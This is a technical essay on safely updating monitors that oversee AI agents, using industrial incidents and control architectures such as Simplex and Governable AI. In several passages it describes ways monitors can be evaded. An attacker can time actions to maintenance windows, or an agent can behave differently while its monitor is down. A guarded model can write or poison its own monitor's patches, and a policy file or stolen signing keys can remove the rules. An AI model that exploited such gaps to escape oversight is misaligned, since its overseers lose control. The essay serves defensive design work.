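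CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives six findings. The company's build tools did not compare the number of fields with the number of values the code supplied, and the code did not check the length of its list before reading from it. The 12 automated test cases all accepted anything in the 21st field. The validator, a separate program that checked each rule file before release, was written to expect 21 values from the code. The company did not test every new rule in the code that would interpret it, and it did not release rules in stages.

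Of these mistakes, the validator's is the most useful to anyone designing a monitor. The validator checked the new rule against a wrong definition. The people who wrote the rule had used the same definition, so the check could not catch their error, which made this a common-cause failure between author and checker. Running the new file on one ordinary Windows computer would very probably have exposed the error.

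Microsoft's certification could not have caught the harmful file either, because the certified version was tested with the rule files that existed at the time and the harmful file came later. An AI monitor's thresholds, rules and exemption lists are also "only data", but they need to be tested on the real monitor, just as new code does.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a computer that crashes every time it starts cannot download a correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. The owner of an air-gapped monitor would have to repair it by hand after every bad update.

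CrowdStrike added the missing length check on 25 July and promised it to customers by 9 August. It began testing every field with specific values and every new rule before release. New rules now go first to a small test group and then to successively larger ones. The company waits after each step and returns to the old rules if something goes wrong. Customers can also choose where and when they receive new rules. CrowdStrike hired two outside companies to review the code.

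### When a small first group helps

The crash happened almost immediately on each machine, so sending the file to a few thousand computers first and waiting an hour would probably have prevented most of the damage. The case therefore supports releasing updates in stages more than it supports long laboratory tests.

The invented numbers show what staging depends on. Suppose the owner of many monitors installs an untested update on 10% of them at once, watches for a day, and then updates the rest. The fault stays open on the other 90% for that day, at a cost of 1.8 units. If a bad update shows itself in the first group, the damage is 20 units instead of 200. Let r be the share of bad updates that show themselves in time. The expected cost is then

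1.8 + 0.05 × (20r + 200(1 − r)) = 11.8 − 9r.

With r = 1 the total is 2.8 units, less than half the 6 units for two days of testing. With r = 0.5 it is 7.3, which is worse. Staging beats the two-day test only if the first group reveals more than about 64% of bad updates. (This leaves out the cost of preparing a second patch, which applies to both.)

Crashes and floods of false alarms are easy to notice, but a monitor that has stopped recognising one kind of attack may look healthy for months, so r could be low for learned monitors. An owner with only one monitor has no first group and has to use a copy instead.

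### Hatch, March 2008

Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically on 7 March 2008, after an engineer updated a computer on the plant's office network. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) reported that the computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The update was meant to synchronize data between the two systems. When the office computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system, and the unit was out of service for 48 hours.

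Accounts differ on whether the cooling water then really fell. In Krebs's version, the safety systems mistook missing data for a fall. But NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), which contains the plant's own notice from the day of the shutdown, describes a real one. The reactor lost its supply of feedwater, the water that replaces what boils away, and shut down when the water level became too low. Emergency pumps started when the level reached 35 inches below the instruments' zero mark, and it fell to about 60 inches below before they restored it. The top of the fuel was about 150 inches below the zero mark, so about 90 inches of water still covered it.

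Both accounts could be partly right if the reset made the control system cut off the feedwater. The notice does not settle this, because the plant was still looking for the cause. Its account of the water level is more reliable because it includes readings and names the pumps that responded. Either way, the protections worked, although operators had to take over one emergency pump system when its flow began to oscillate.

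Nobody had updated a safety system. The engineer did not know that the software would write to the control network. Other technicians knew that some computers on the two networks could communicate in both directions, but they had not yet acted on it. The plant later removed the network connections between the affected servers. An impact analysis of the kind the IEC standards require would have had to identify which other machines the updated computer could change. For an AI monitor, the equivalent analysis covers its logging server, the tool that labels its training data, and any dashboard that can change a threshold.

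### The Airbus A320, November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes US investigators' records. According to the French investigators' preliminary account (BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*), the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened as one flight-control computer took over from another.

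The affected computer, the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), moves surfaces that control the aircraft's pitch and roll. It contains protections that can override the pilots, but it is not a separate monitor. EASA, the European aviation regulator, later confirmed that a software update had introduced the weakness.

On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2025-0268-E* (2025), issued the same day, barred affected aircraft from carrying passengers after 29 November until their operators had replaced software version L104 with the older L103+. Airlines could still make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where staff could do the work. On 1 December Airbus (2025) said that fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft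 still needed the change.

This is fast for an update that technicians install by hand. They carry a device called a data loader into the cockpit and connect it by cable, a method meant to prevent cyberattacks, according to Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025). American Airlines had 209 affected aircraft and expected to spend about two hours on many of them. By Saturday, the day after the alert, only four still needed the update, Fortune (2025) reported.

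The work could go quickly because L103+ had been in service before, so nobody had to write or certify new software, and airlines could work on their fleets at the same time. Engineers could also go back to L103+ without fully explaining the fault, because the older version did not have the weakness. SIDC, a Belgian solar research centre, notes that no solar proton event was in progress in late October and that most specialists consider a cosmic ray more likely.

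The slowest steps after the alert were identifying the affected aircraft and getting the equipment to fix them. Airbus did not have a complete, current record of the version on each aircraft, and its first alert had no serial numbers, so airlines had to work out which of their aircraft it covered. At least one large airline had too few data loaders, and some older aircraft needed new computers instead of new software. In the United States, the directive applied to 2,007 aircraft, but only about 550 might have needed work, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). The owner of several isolated monitors can avoid most of these delays by keeping a list of the version on each one and enough spare equipment to update them all at once.

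A rule that accepts only higher version numbers would have blocked this repair. If an isolated monitor has such a rule, its owner can re-sign the older software under a higher number and store that file before anything goes wrong.

The case also does not show that older software is generally safer. Regulators had previously required airlines to update the same computer because blocked sensors could trigger its protections when nothing was wrong. According to the US Department of Transportation, that update made the computer better at detecting blocked sensors. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), in force since 22 July, now also allows versions later than L104, as long as they do not have the fault.

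### What to do in the meantime

While a patch is being tested, the owner can reduce the harm from the open fault by restricting the guarded system. Grounding the A320s restricted them completely. The owner of an AI agent might cut off its network access, or let it read files but not delete them. In the invented example, limits that reduced the daily harm from an exploited fault from 20 units to 2 would make two days of testing worthwhile again. Restrictions also make the system less useful, and people who find them annoying may switch them off, so they work better for days than for months.

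The new version can also run alongside the old one. Both receive the same actions, but only the old version's decisions take effect, and reviewers look at the cases where the two disagree. This quickly shows whether the new version blocks too much. A monitor that checks 10,000 harmless actions a day and wrongly blocks 0.4% of them produces 40 false alarms a day, so reviewers would notice a doubling within a day or two.

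The rate of missed attacks takes far longer to measure. To be 95% confident that the new version misses fewer than 1% of dangerous actions, the owner would have to see it catch about 300 in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If agents attempt one dangerous action a day, that takes most of a year. Replaying stored attacks is faster but only covers attacks that somebody has collected.

Silent running also doesn't show how an agent would respond to refusals from the new version. An agent that is refused may try a different route, but the silent version never refuses anything. The new version should have its own process or machine, because a fault in it could crash the system it shares even if its decisions are ignored, as CrowdStrike's faulty file would have crashed Windows.

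If a fault is too dangerous to leave unpatched during silent tests, the owner can run the old and new versions together and allow an action only if neither blocks it. The new version starts catching the new attack immediately, and the old version still catches anything the new one has lost the ability to catch. If each wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, together they wrongly block at most 0.8%. This is probably the best emergency arrangement for a monitor with enough spare computing power, but it doesn't protect against an update that blocks everything.

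Owners with several redundant monitors can update them one at a time, but the benefit depends on how the monitors vote. If any one monitor can stop an action, updating the first has much the same effect as letting both the old and new versions block actions. If two out of three must agree, the two old monitors can outvote the new one, so an attack that only the new version recognises will still get through until a second monitor is updated. Using different kinds of monitors also helps. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty CrowdStrike file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

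Before installing a patch, the owner should test the rollback by restoring the old version on a test machine, once from a working copy of the new version and once after the new version has failed to start. Rolling back a probe may also require restoring the version of the guarded model that the probe was fitted to.

### Switching a monitor off to service it

A monitor that is off for maintenance misses everything, and the guarded system may still be running. This downtime matters more for a monitor that otherwise misses little. At Sangfor's pace of updating, a monitor that is off for two hours per update is off for about 1.9% of the year. That raises the overall share of dangerous actions missed from 10% to about 11.7% for a weaker monitor, but from 0.1% to about 2%, roughly twenty times as high, for a stronger one.

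These figures assume that dangerous actions are spread evenly over time. But an intruder who knows the maintenance schedule can wait for the monitor to go down, and an agent that can tell whether its monitor is responding might behave differently when the monitor is not.

Redundancy helps less during servicing than owners may expect. In the earlier example, the two partly independent protections fail together about 0.059% of the time. With one out of service, the chance of failure is 1%, about 17 times as high.

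Switching a protection back on can also cause problems. In an earlier event at Hatch Unit 2, described in a plant report to the NRC, staff had bypassed a protection during a test. It monitors the water level in a tank that fills when the reactor shuts down. Following the procedure, staff returned the switch to normal without waiting for the tank to drain, so the protection tripped as soon as it was back in service. The plant changed the procedure so that staff first check that the high-level alarm has cleared. The error was in the safe direction, but false trips give people a reason to leave the bypass on longer next time.

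The safest order is to start the new version before stopping the old one. If that is impossible, the owner should stop or restrict the guarded system, service the monitor, and test it with a few known attacks before letting the guarded system resume. Any bypass should end automatically after a fixed time because someone may forget to end it, just as the safety controllers in Saudi Arabia needed an alarm in case someone left a key in the wrong position.

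### Approving changes in advance

In regulated industries, approval can take longer than any other stage, because a regulator or outside assessor may have to review each significant change. Medical device regulators have found a way to do much of this work before the fault appears.

In December 2022 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

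- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer expects to make;
- a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a new version fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A significant change that the plan does not describe needs the ordinary review.

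No such rule covers monitors for AI agents, but their owners could use the same method. A plan might let the on-duty engineer set a threshold anywhere between 6 and 8, if the monitor then flags no more than 1% of 1,000 trusted harmless prompts and catches at least 95% of the stored attacks in every category. New weights might need stricter tests and a second signature, and new program code would fall outside the plan. The engineer could then correct a threshold at night without waiting for approval, because reviewers would have set the limits in advance, without time pressure.

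A plan like this covers only changes that somebody foresaw. It is easy to foresee raising a threshold after an update to the guarded model, but harder to foresee giving the monitor a new kind of input, as Anthropic did when it let one classifier read the question and the answer together.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. It requires an independent body to take part in assessing safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when it recognises a person nearby. It is less clear that a model whose weights stay fixed between updates counts as self-evolving, so a manufacturer of one would do well to ask the independent body early.

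The regulation also separates planned changes from unplanned ones. A "substantial modification" is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for whatever the change affects. As with the American plans, describing a change beforehand makes it much easier to carry out.

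Two of its technical requirements are directly relevant to isolated monitors. Machinery must record each version of safety software loaded into it and keep that record for five years after the version is loaded. If a machine's control system is self-evolving and works with some autonomy, it must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. A completely sealed learned monitor in such a machine would be hard to reconcile with the second requirement.

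### When AI writes the patch

Language models can write a code change, or thousands of training examples, in minutes. This shortens the repair stage but does little to speed up transport or installation. A reviewer who used to see one patch a week may now see several a day, and people who approve many routine requests become careless, as Anthropic's paid testers did.

The guarded model is the worst choice to write a patch for its own monitor. Even if training has given it no reason to weaken the monitor, it will tend to overlook dangers it does not recognise, which are the ones the monitor most needs to catch. If the model does have an aim that the monitor obstructs, writing the patch gives it the access to the update channel that isolation was meant to prevent. Writing the monitor's training examples gives the model nearly as much influence as writing the code, because it decides which attacks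 are left out of the next version's training.

It is worth having a second model review the patch, but the reviewer may share blind spots with the model that wrote it, just as a monitor can with the model it guards. If 30% of bad patches contain a flaw that neither model can recognise, at least 30% of bad patches will pass review. Checkers that are not AI can also share an author's mistake, as CrowdStrike's validator did.

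Some checks depend less on the reviewer's judgement. People, or a model from a different developer, can write tests before the patch exists and hide some of them from the patch's author. The new version can then be tested on a copy of the real monitor. The owner can limit quick installation of AI-written patches to those that stay within limits approved in advance, such as a range for the threshold, and send the rest to people who have time to examine them.

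Someone still has to sign the patch. The signer can read and understand a change to a short rule, but can judge new weights only by their test results, no matter who or what trained them. The signer should therefore know who chose the tests and who ran them, and should refuse to sign if the guarded model did either.

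## Can the fixed part of a monitor be separated from the part that changes?

A monitor can have a small core that almost never changes and a learned layer that its owner updates often. If the learned layer can only add restrictions, no update to it can permit an action that the core forbids. This guarantee covers only dangers that a fixed rule can recognise. Fixed rules can recognise most of the danger in a boiler but very little of the danger in a conversation.

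### Simplex

The idea goes back to Simplex, an architecture for control software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to help factories whose managers were afraid to upgrade. In one of their examples, a research department had found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality with a small software change. But the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the whole process, so the line manager refused to install the improvement.

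Redundant computers that vote did not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

Simplex avoids the paradox because it does not require the programs to agree. It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified;
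- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers have verified;
- a decision rule, which lets the complex controller run only while the simple one could still recover from whatever it does.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list but not add, remove or alter items, and a short routine checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, so engineers can replace the fast program without verifying the new one.

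A control system may have no way to check whether a command is correct, so the decision rule checks whether the command would lead to a state that the simple controller can handle. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used methods that had been used on the 747 for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can manage.

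Engineers upgrade the complex controller by running the new version in the background alongside the old one and switching over once its outputs settle. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced a pendulum upright. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran, with any bugs they liked, and reported that the changes could improve control but not worsen it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a process used to make semiconductors.

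Simplex was therefore meant from the beginning to make upgrades safe, but it protects only upgrades to the guarded part. The simple controller and the decision rule have to be correct already. A version with three computers also tolerates faults in one computer's system software, because the other two can remove that computer from control. But if engineers install the same faulty decision rule on all three, nothing else can catch the mistake. The owner of an AI monitor has to change the part that Simplex needs to be correct already.

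### Separating the two on one computer

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built Simplex for equipment that neural networks control. They used a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into separate virtual machines. One machine runs the network, and they treat it as untrustworthy. The other runs the safety monitor and the simple controller, and only it can operate the motors.

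Their first test used a pendulum on a rotating arm. The monitor combines two angles and two speeds into a single index,

xᵀPx,

where x is the list of four measurements and P is a fixed table of weights. The index is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still. Below 1, the simple controller should be able to recover it.

A simplified index with invented numbers, (tilt/20)² + (speed/100)², shows why the measurements have to be combined. A tilt of 16 degrees contributes 0.64, and a speed of 70 degrees per second contributes 0.49. Either would be acceptable alone, but together they give 1.13, so the monitor should already have taken over. In the real system, the monitor returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1, which stopped the two controllers from constantly swapping. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the simple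 controller brought it back.

The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor. A laser sensor measured the distance to walls and obstacles, and the monitor divided the space around the rover into three zones. It limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second when a wall or obstacle was in the outer zone and to 1 metre per second when one was in the middle zone. If one was in the inner zone, the monitor stopped the rover until a person approved a restart. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within the sensor's 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls and the rover finished the course.

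The network and the monitor both depended on the laser's distance readings, so a wrong reading could have misled them at the same time.

These tests show that the arrangement works, but they give no failure rate and did not include an upgrade. The fixed part also involved compromises. A full version of Simplex predicts where the next command would take the system, but Nesti and colleagues checked only the pendulum's current state because they were short of computing time. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) states the general condition that a monitor must switch early enough for the fallback to work, and checking only the current state puts this at risk. On the rover, Nesti and colleagues made the side zones small because more cautious ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. A fixed limit can therefore include a judgement about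 usefulness that its owner may later want to revise.

An upgraded network can also be too slow. The complete pendulum control loop, including the network's response, took up to 3.98 milliseconds, and the deadline was 4 milliseconds. A larger network might miss the deadline. The monitor would then switch to the simple controller, which would keep the system safe but make the upgrade useless.

More recent designs use the same structure with language models. *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations, puts a rules engine between its learned agents and a set of verified programs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also builds on Simplex to supervise learned controllers in operation.

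### A fixed core with a learned layer

Simplex treats the guarded system as the untrusted part. An owner can apply the same idea a second time, inside the monitor, by treating its learned layer as untrusted too. The core enforces a few hard limits. The learned layer judges everything else, and an action runs only if both allow it. If C is the set of actions that the core allows and L is the set that the learned layer allows, the monitor allows

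C ∩ L,

the actions that belong to both sets. Changing L can never add an action that is missing from C.

For example, a monitor might oversee an agent that manages a clinic's patient records. The monitor's fixed core forbids any change to the backups, limits deletions to 100 records an hour, and allows connections only to 20 approved addresses. Its learned layer reads the user's request and decides whether each of the agent's actions fits it.

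| Proposed action | Core | Learned layer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct a patient's address, as requested | Allows | Allows | The action runs |
| Delete the backups to free up space | Blocks | Allows by mistake | The core prevents the harm |
| Send an approved supplier a report that names patients | Allows | Allows by mistake | The harm occurs |
| Correct another address after a bad update | Allows | Blocks by mistake | The agent can do nothing |

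In the backup case, the user had asked for more disk space, and the learned layer took this as consent to delete the backups. The core only has to recognise where the backups are. It would stop the deletion even if an intruder had replaced the learned layer with one that allows everything.

The report to the supplier stays within the core's limits, because the address is approved and nothing gets deleted. The learned layer misses the problem because its training contained no similar case. The owner could make the core block all reports to suppliers, but sending them is part of the agent's job, so the repair has to be in the learned layer.

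In the last case, someone has set the learned layer's threshold to zero by mistake, so it blocks every action and the core cannot overrule it. The monitor has failed closed. This may be harmless if the agent was idle, but not if it was halfway through moving records to a new system. Simplex has a simple controller for such cases. The monitor's nearest equivalent would be a short list of actions the core can permit on its own, such as undoing the current change and stopping. Since these actions bypass the learned layer, they must be safe whenever the agent uses them.

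The program that installs updates should also belong to the core. If the learned layer had to approve updates, a faulty version could block its own repair. After each update, the core could run a stored set of harmless requests and restore the previous version if the new one blocked too many. The core only has to count refusals for this check, but it should not count those in live traffic, because an attacker could force a rollback by sending many requests that the monitor ought to refuse.

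The learned layer can only add to the core's restrictions, but a new version of the layer may still allow things that the previous version blocked. The owner could prevent this by keeping every old version in service and allowing only the actions that all versions approve, but their false alarms would accumulate. If each of 84 versions wrongly blocked a different 0.4% of harmless actions, together they would block about a third. In practice, the owner has to be able to remove learned restrictions, so an intruder who takes over the update channel can remove all of them.

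A test from industrial software helps to show whether a monitor's core is really fixed. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for evaluating the actions that language models recommend to plant operators. The tool keeps its common checks separate from versioned files about each plant. If a new plant needs undocumented special logic in the common part, the paper considers the separation to have failed. Similarly, if a monitor's core needs changing each time the company adopts a new program, the core contains too much of the changing part.

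ADMITBench also has hard checks, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for failing one. A monitor's core needs such checks too. Anthropic's production system averages the scores of a probe and a text classifier, which is sensible for two uncertain judgements, but a hard limit should not be averaged with other scores.

### Governable AI

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious version of a fixed engine with changeable rules. It proposes a monitor for AI systems that control physical equipment, such as cars, and offers a proof that, under its assumptions, even an infinitely intelligent and hostile AI could not get past the monitor.

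The AI sends every command to a rule enforcement module on a separate device. Only this module can reach the steering, motors and brakes. It can refuse or correct a command. If the AI commands a steering angle too sharp for the car's speed, the module substitutes the sharpest permitted angle.

The module's code includes a rule engine, which engineers would test exhaustively and check with mathematical tools. The rules are data. A traffic authority could write them in something close to ordinary language, and an interpreter in the module would translate them into a formal version. This lets traffic experts change the rules without rewriting the software.

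The module and the rules have separate signing keys and terminals. Each terminal is an offline computer that can stay switched off when nobody is signing. The secret key never leaves a chip in a USB device that the signer keeps. The signed rules can reach the car by any route, because the module checks their version number and signature before loading them.

Wang and colleagues also allow a rule change to require signatures from several people. Their design is a workable answer to the question Simplex leaves open, because the rules can change while the engine stays the same. But a new rule file can also make the monitor less strict. Someone who stole enough keys could sign an empty set of rules, and the engine would then enforce no rules. It would be safer to build a few limits into the engine that no rule file can remove.

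The proof depends on three assumptions. The AI and the equipment run on physically separate devices, attacks come only through software or networks, and people can write adequate rules. In symbols, the assumption about rules is that some set of rules q exists for which

rectify(c, q, s) ∈ Acceptable(s)

for every command c and every state s of the car. Here rectify is the module's correction of the command, and Acceptable(s) is the set of commands that are safe in that state. The proof then uses the properties of hashes and signatures to show that the module really is the signed module and that it has loaded q. Every command that reaches the car is therefore acceptable.

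Most of that conclusion is already in the assumption. If a set of rules makes every command acceptable, and the module applies those rules, every command will be acceptable. The cryptography helps establish that the module applies the signed rules, which is valuable, but it cannot show that the rules are good. The proof also requires the signers to have found and signed an adequate set of rules, not just that one exists. Wang and colleagues list gaps in the rules as one of nine possible attack paths, but treat them as outside the scope of their paper.

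A maximum speed is an easy driving rule to write, but "slow down for obstacles" is harder because something has to recognise the obstacles. If a learned model does this from camera images and makes a mistake, the engine will apply its rule correctly to a wrong description of the road. The engine's decision logic also has no memory of its own, so to enforce a limit of 100 deletions an hour, it would need another component to supply a running count.

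Wang and colleagues reply that people can update the rules, so the rules need to cover only present and near-future risks. This makes the assumption more believable, but it also makes safety depend on someone noticing each new risk and signing a suitable rule in time, so the monitor can become outdated like any other.

The proof for Governable AI excludes physical attacks, which is reasonable for a guarded building but much less so for a car parked on the street. An AI with network access might also persuade or pay someone to rewire the equipment. FlexHEG tries to deal with physical tampering by using a sealed enclosure.

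The proof also misses some of the software attacks it is meant to cover, because an approved program can still have flaws that an attacker could exploit while it runs. The prototype runs on Linux and has to process whatever the AI sends it, so a flaw in that software could let the AI take over a genuine, correctly signed module. Engineers may be able to verify a small rule engine completely, but verifying a whole operating system is far harder.

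Wang and colleagues are also too confident about cryptography. They say that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a signature only by trying every key. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists, and a large quantum computer could break all three signature schemes they suggest.

The experiments are small. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, planned routes across grid maps while the module checked that each step stayed on the road.

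| Map size | Success without the module | Success with the module |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

The experiment used ten random maps of each size. When the model tried to leave the road, the module returned the error and prompted it for another move. The results show that a complete rule and repeated attempts can make an unreliable planner comply. But in this small world, "stay on the road" covers every danger, so the experiment does not address the difficulty of writing adequate rules. Wang and colleagues also confirmed that the system would not load an altered module or rule file, and that it denied another program access to the controls. They did not report an attempt to exploit a flaw in the running software.

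### 3D Guard-Layer

*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes putting both monitoring and learning in hardware, on a safety chip stacked directly on the AI chip of a device such as a car or drone. The safety chip would monitor the AI chip's activity and heat, run its own "shadow" models, and take over if it detected an attack. Because it works locally, it could continue during a network failure.

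The shadow models would keep learning about attacks and would exchange information with AI systems in the cloud, which makes the cloud connection an update channel into the safety chip. Kurshan and colleagues list compromised software updates among the threats to such devices, but do not explain how the chip would check what it learns or receives. Continuous learning would also conflict with the advice in TR 5469 that AI with any influence on safety should learn only during development.

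The paper estimates that manufacturing costs would rise by 3.75% for more expensive systems and by up to nearly 60% for the cheapest. It contains no experiments on how well the chip would detect attacks, so the chip is a design idea with much less evidence behind it than the hypervisor system.

### Monitors that read a written policy

A learned layer does not always need new weights when its owner's requirements change. Most safety classifiers learn a policy from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that instead take the written policy as input each time they classify something, so the owner can change the policy by editing the text.

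OpenAI uses an internal tool of the same kind, called Safety Reasoner. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power, so smaller classifiers select which content Safety Reasoner reviews. This can limit the effect of a policy edit. For example, a new rule about gambling has no effect if the classifiers never pass on conversations about gambling.

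Written policies suit an isolated monitor well in some respects. A few pages of text are easy to carry across an air gap, and a reviewer can read exactly what has changed, which is impossible with weights. Updating the policy should help most when the definition of harm changes. It will probably help less when a familiar harm is disguised in a new way, because the model may not recognise the harm however clear the policy is.

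The accuracy figures are a reason for caution. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model classified 46.3% of test items correctly under several policies at once, and the smaller one 43.6%. An error on any policy counts as a failure, so a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score about 47% if its errors were unrelated. Both models did slightly better than GPT-5-thinking, a much larger general model. But OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

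Some guard models accept a new policy but don't actually apply it. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard-Gen takes the policy as input but still uses its own fixed categories of harm. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image classifiers by keeping the picture the same and changing the policy so that the right answer changes. One classifier scored 62.5 on kinds of policy that appeared in the benchmark's training data, but only 39.5 on policy definitions held out of it. An owner should therefore test each edited policy with examples whose correct answer has changed and examples whose answer should stay the same.

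The model's explanation does not replace this test. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented statements that do not match the policy the model was asked to apply.

The policy file is also an update channel. Anyone who can edit it can disable much of the monitor by adding one broad exemption, without knowing any machine learning. The file needs the same protection as new weights, including a signature and a check for old versions. Policies can also come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. These can save developers work, but a developer who automatically installed new versions from any supplier would give that supplier control over part of the monitor.

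It may also be possible to influence the monitor through the content it reviews. In the *SafePyramid* (2026) tests, gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy and the conversation through separate channels, but the same model reads both as text. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the gpt-oss-safeguard models break an instruction with higher authority. The larger model resisted 73% of the attempts and the smaller one 51%, and both did worse than the models they were built from. These tests used ordinary chat, which is not the models' intended use, so they do not measure how often hostile content would change a classification. The results still suggest that separate channels are a much weaker barrier than separate machines.

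### How much can the core protect?

A fixed rule can limit speed, pressure, spending, deletions or network addresses because a program can measure them. It cannot limit most harmful meaning in language this way. A message telling a patient to take two tablets may be good advice or a dangerous mistake, depending on the medicine and the patient. A limit on the message's length or destination would not distinguish the two.

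Recent work on agents raises similar doubts. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that designers cannot list all the ways an agent might fail. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) regards the use of Simplex and similar methods for language-model agents as an open question, because these agents fail through things like faulty reasoning and ignored protocols, not broken hardware or explicit logic errors. These arguments make it unlikely that any fixed list will cover every danger, but hard limits are still useful. For example, a limit on deletions works whatever reasoning led the agent to try to delete the files.

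Suppose the core stops a share h of dangerous actions, and the learned layer misses a share m of the rest. The whole monitor then misses

(1 − h)m.

The table uses invented values of h and assumes that the learned layer normally misses 10%. After the worst possible update, it misses everything.

| Guarded system | Share the core stops | Missed normally | Missed after the worst update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
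| Robot arm | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Coding agent | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Chatbot | 5% | 9.5% | 95% |

In the robot arm's monitor, the fixed core keeps most of the protection in place even if an intruder controls the learned layer. The chatbot's monitor has nearly all its protection in the learned layer, which has to change most often. Separating the core from that layer prevents a few specific disasters, but it does not make updates to the learned layer much less dangerous.

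An owner can increase the core's share by giving the guarded system less freedom. An agent that can write only to a temporary copy of its files is easier to protect with fixed rules than one that can change the originals. But the system can then do less of its work, as happened under Hempel and colleagues' strict policy.

An owner can estimate how much of the monitor's protection comes from the core by replaying stored attacks and past incidents with the learned layer switched off. If the core stops only a few of them, updates to the learned layer need almost the same safeguards as changes to the core, including several signatures and thorough testing, even though these updates arrive far more often.
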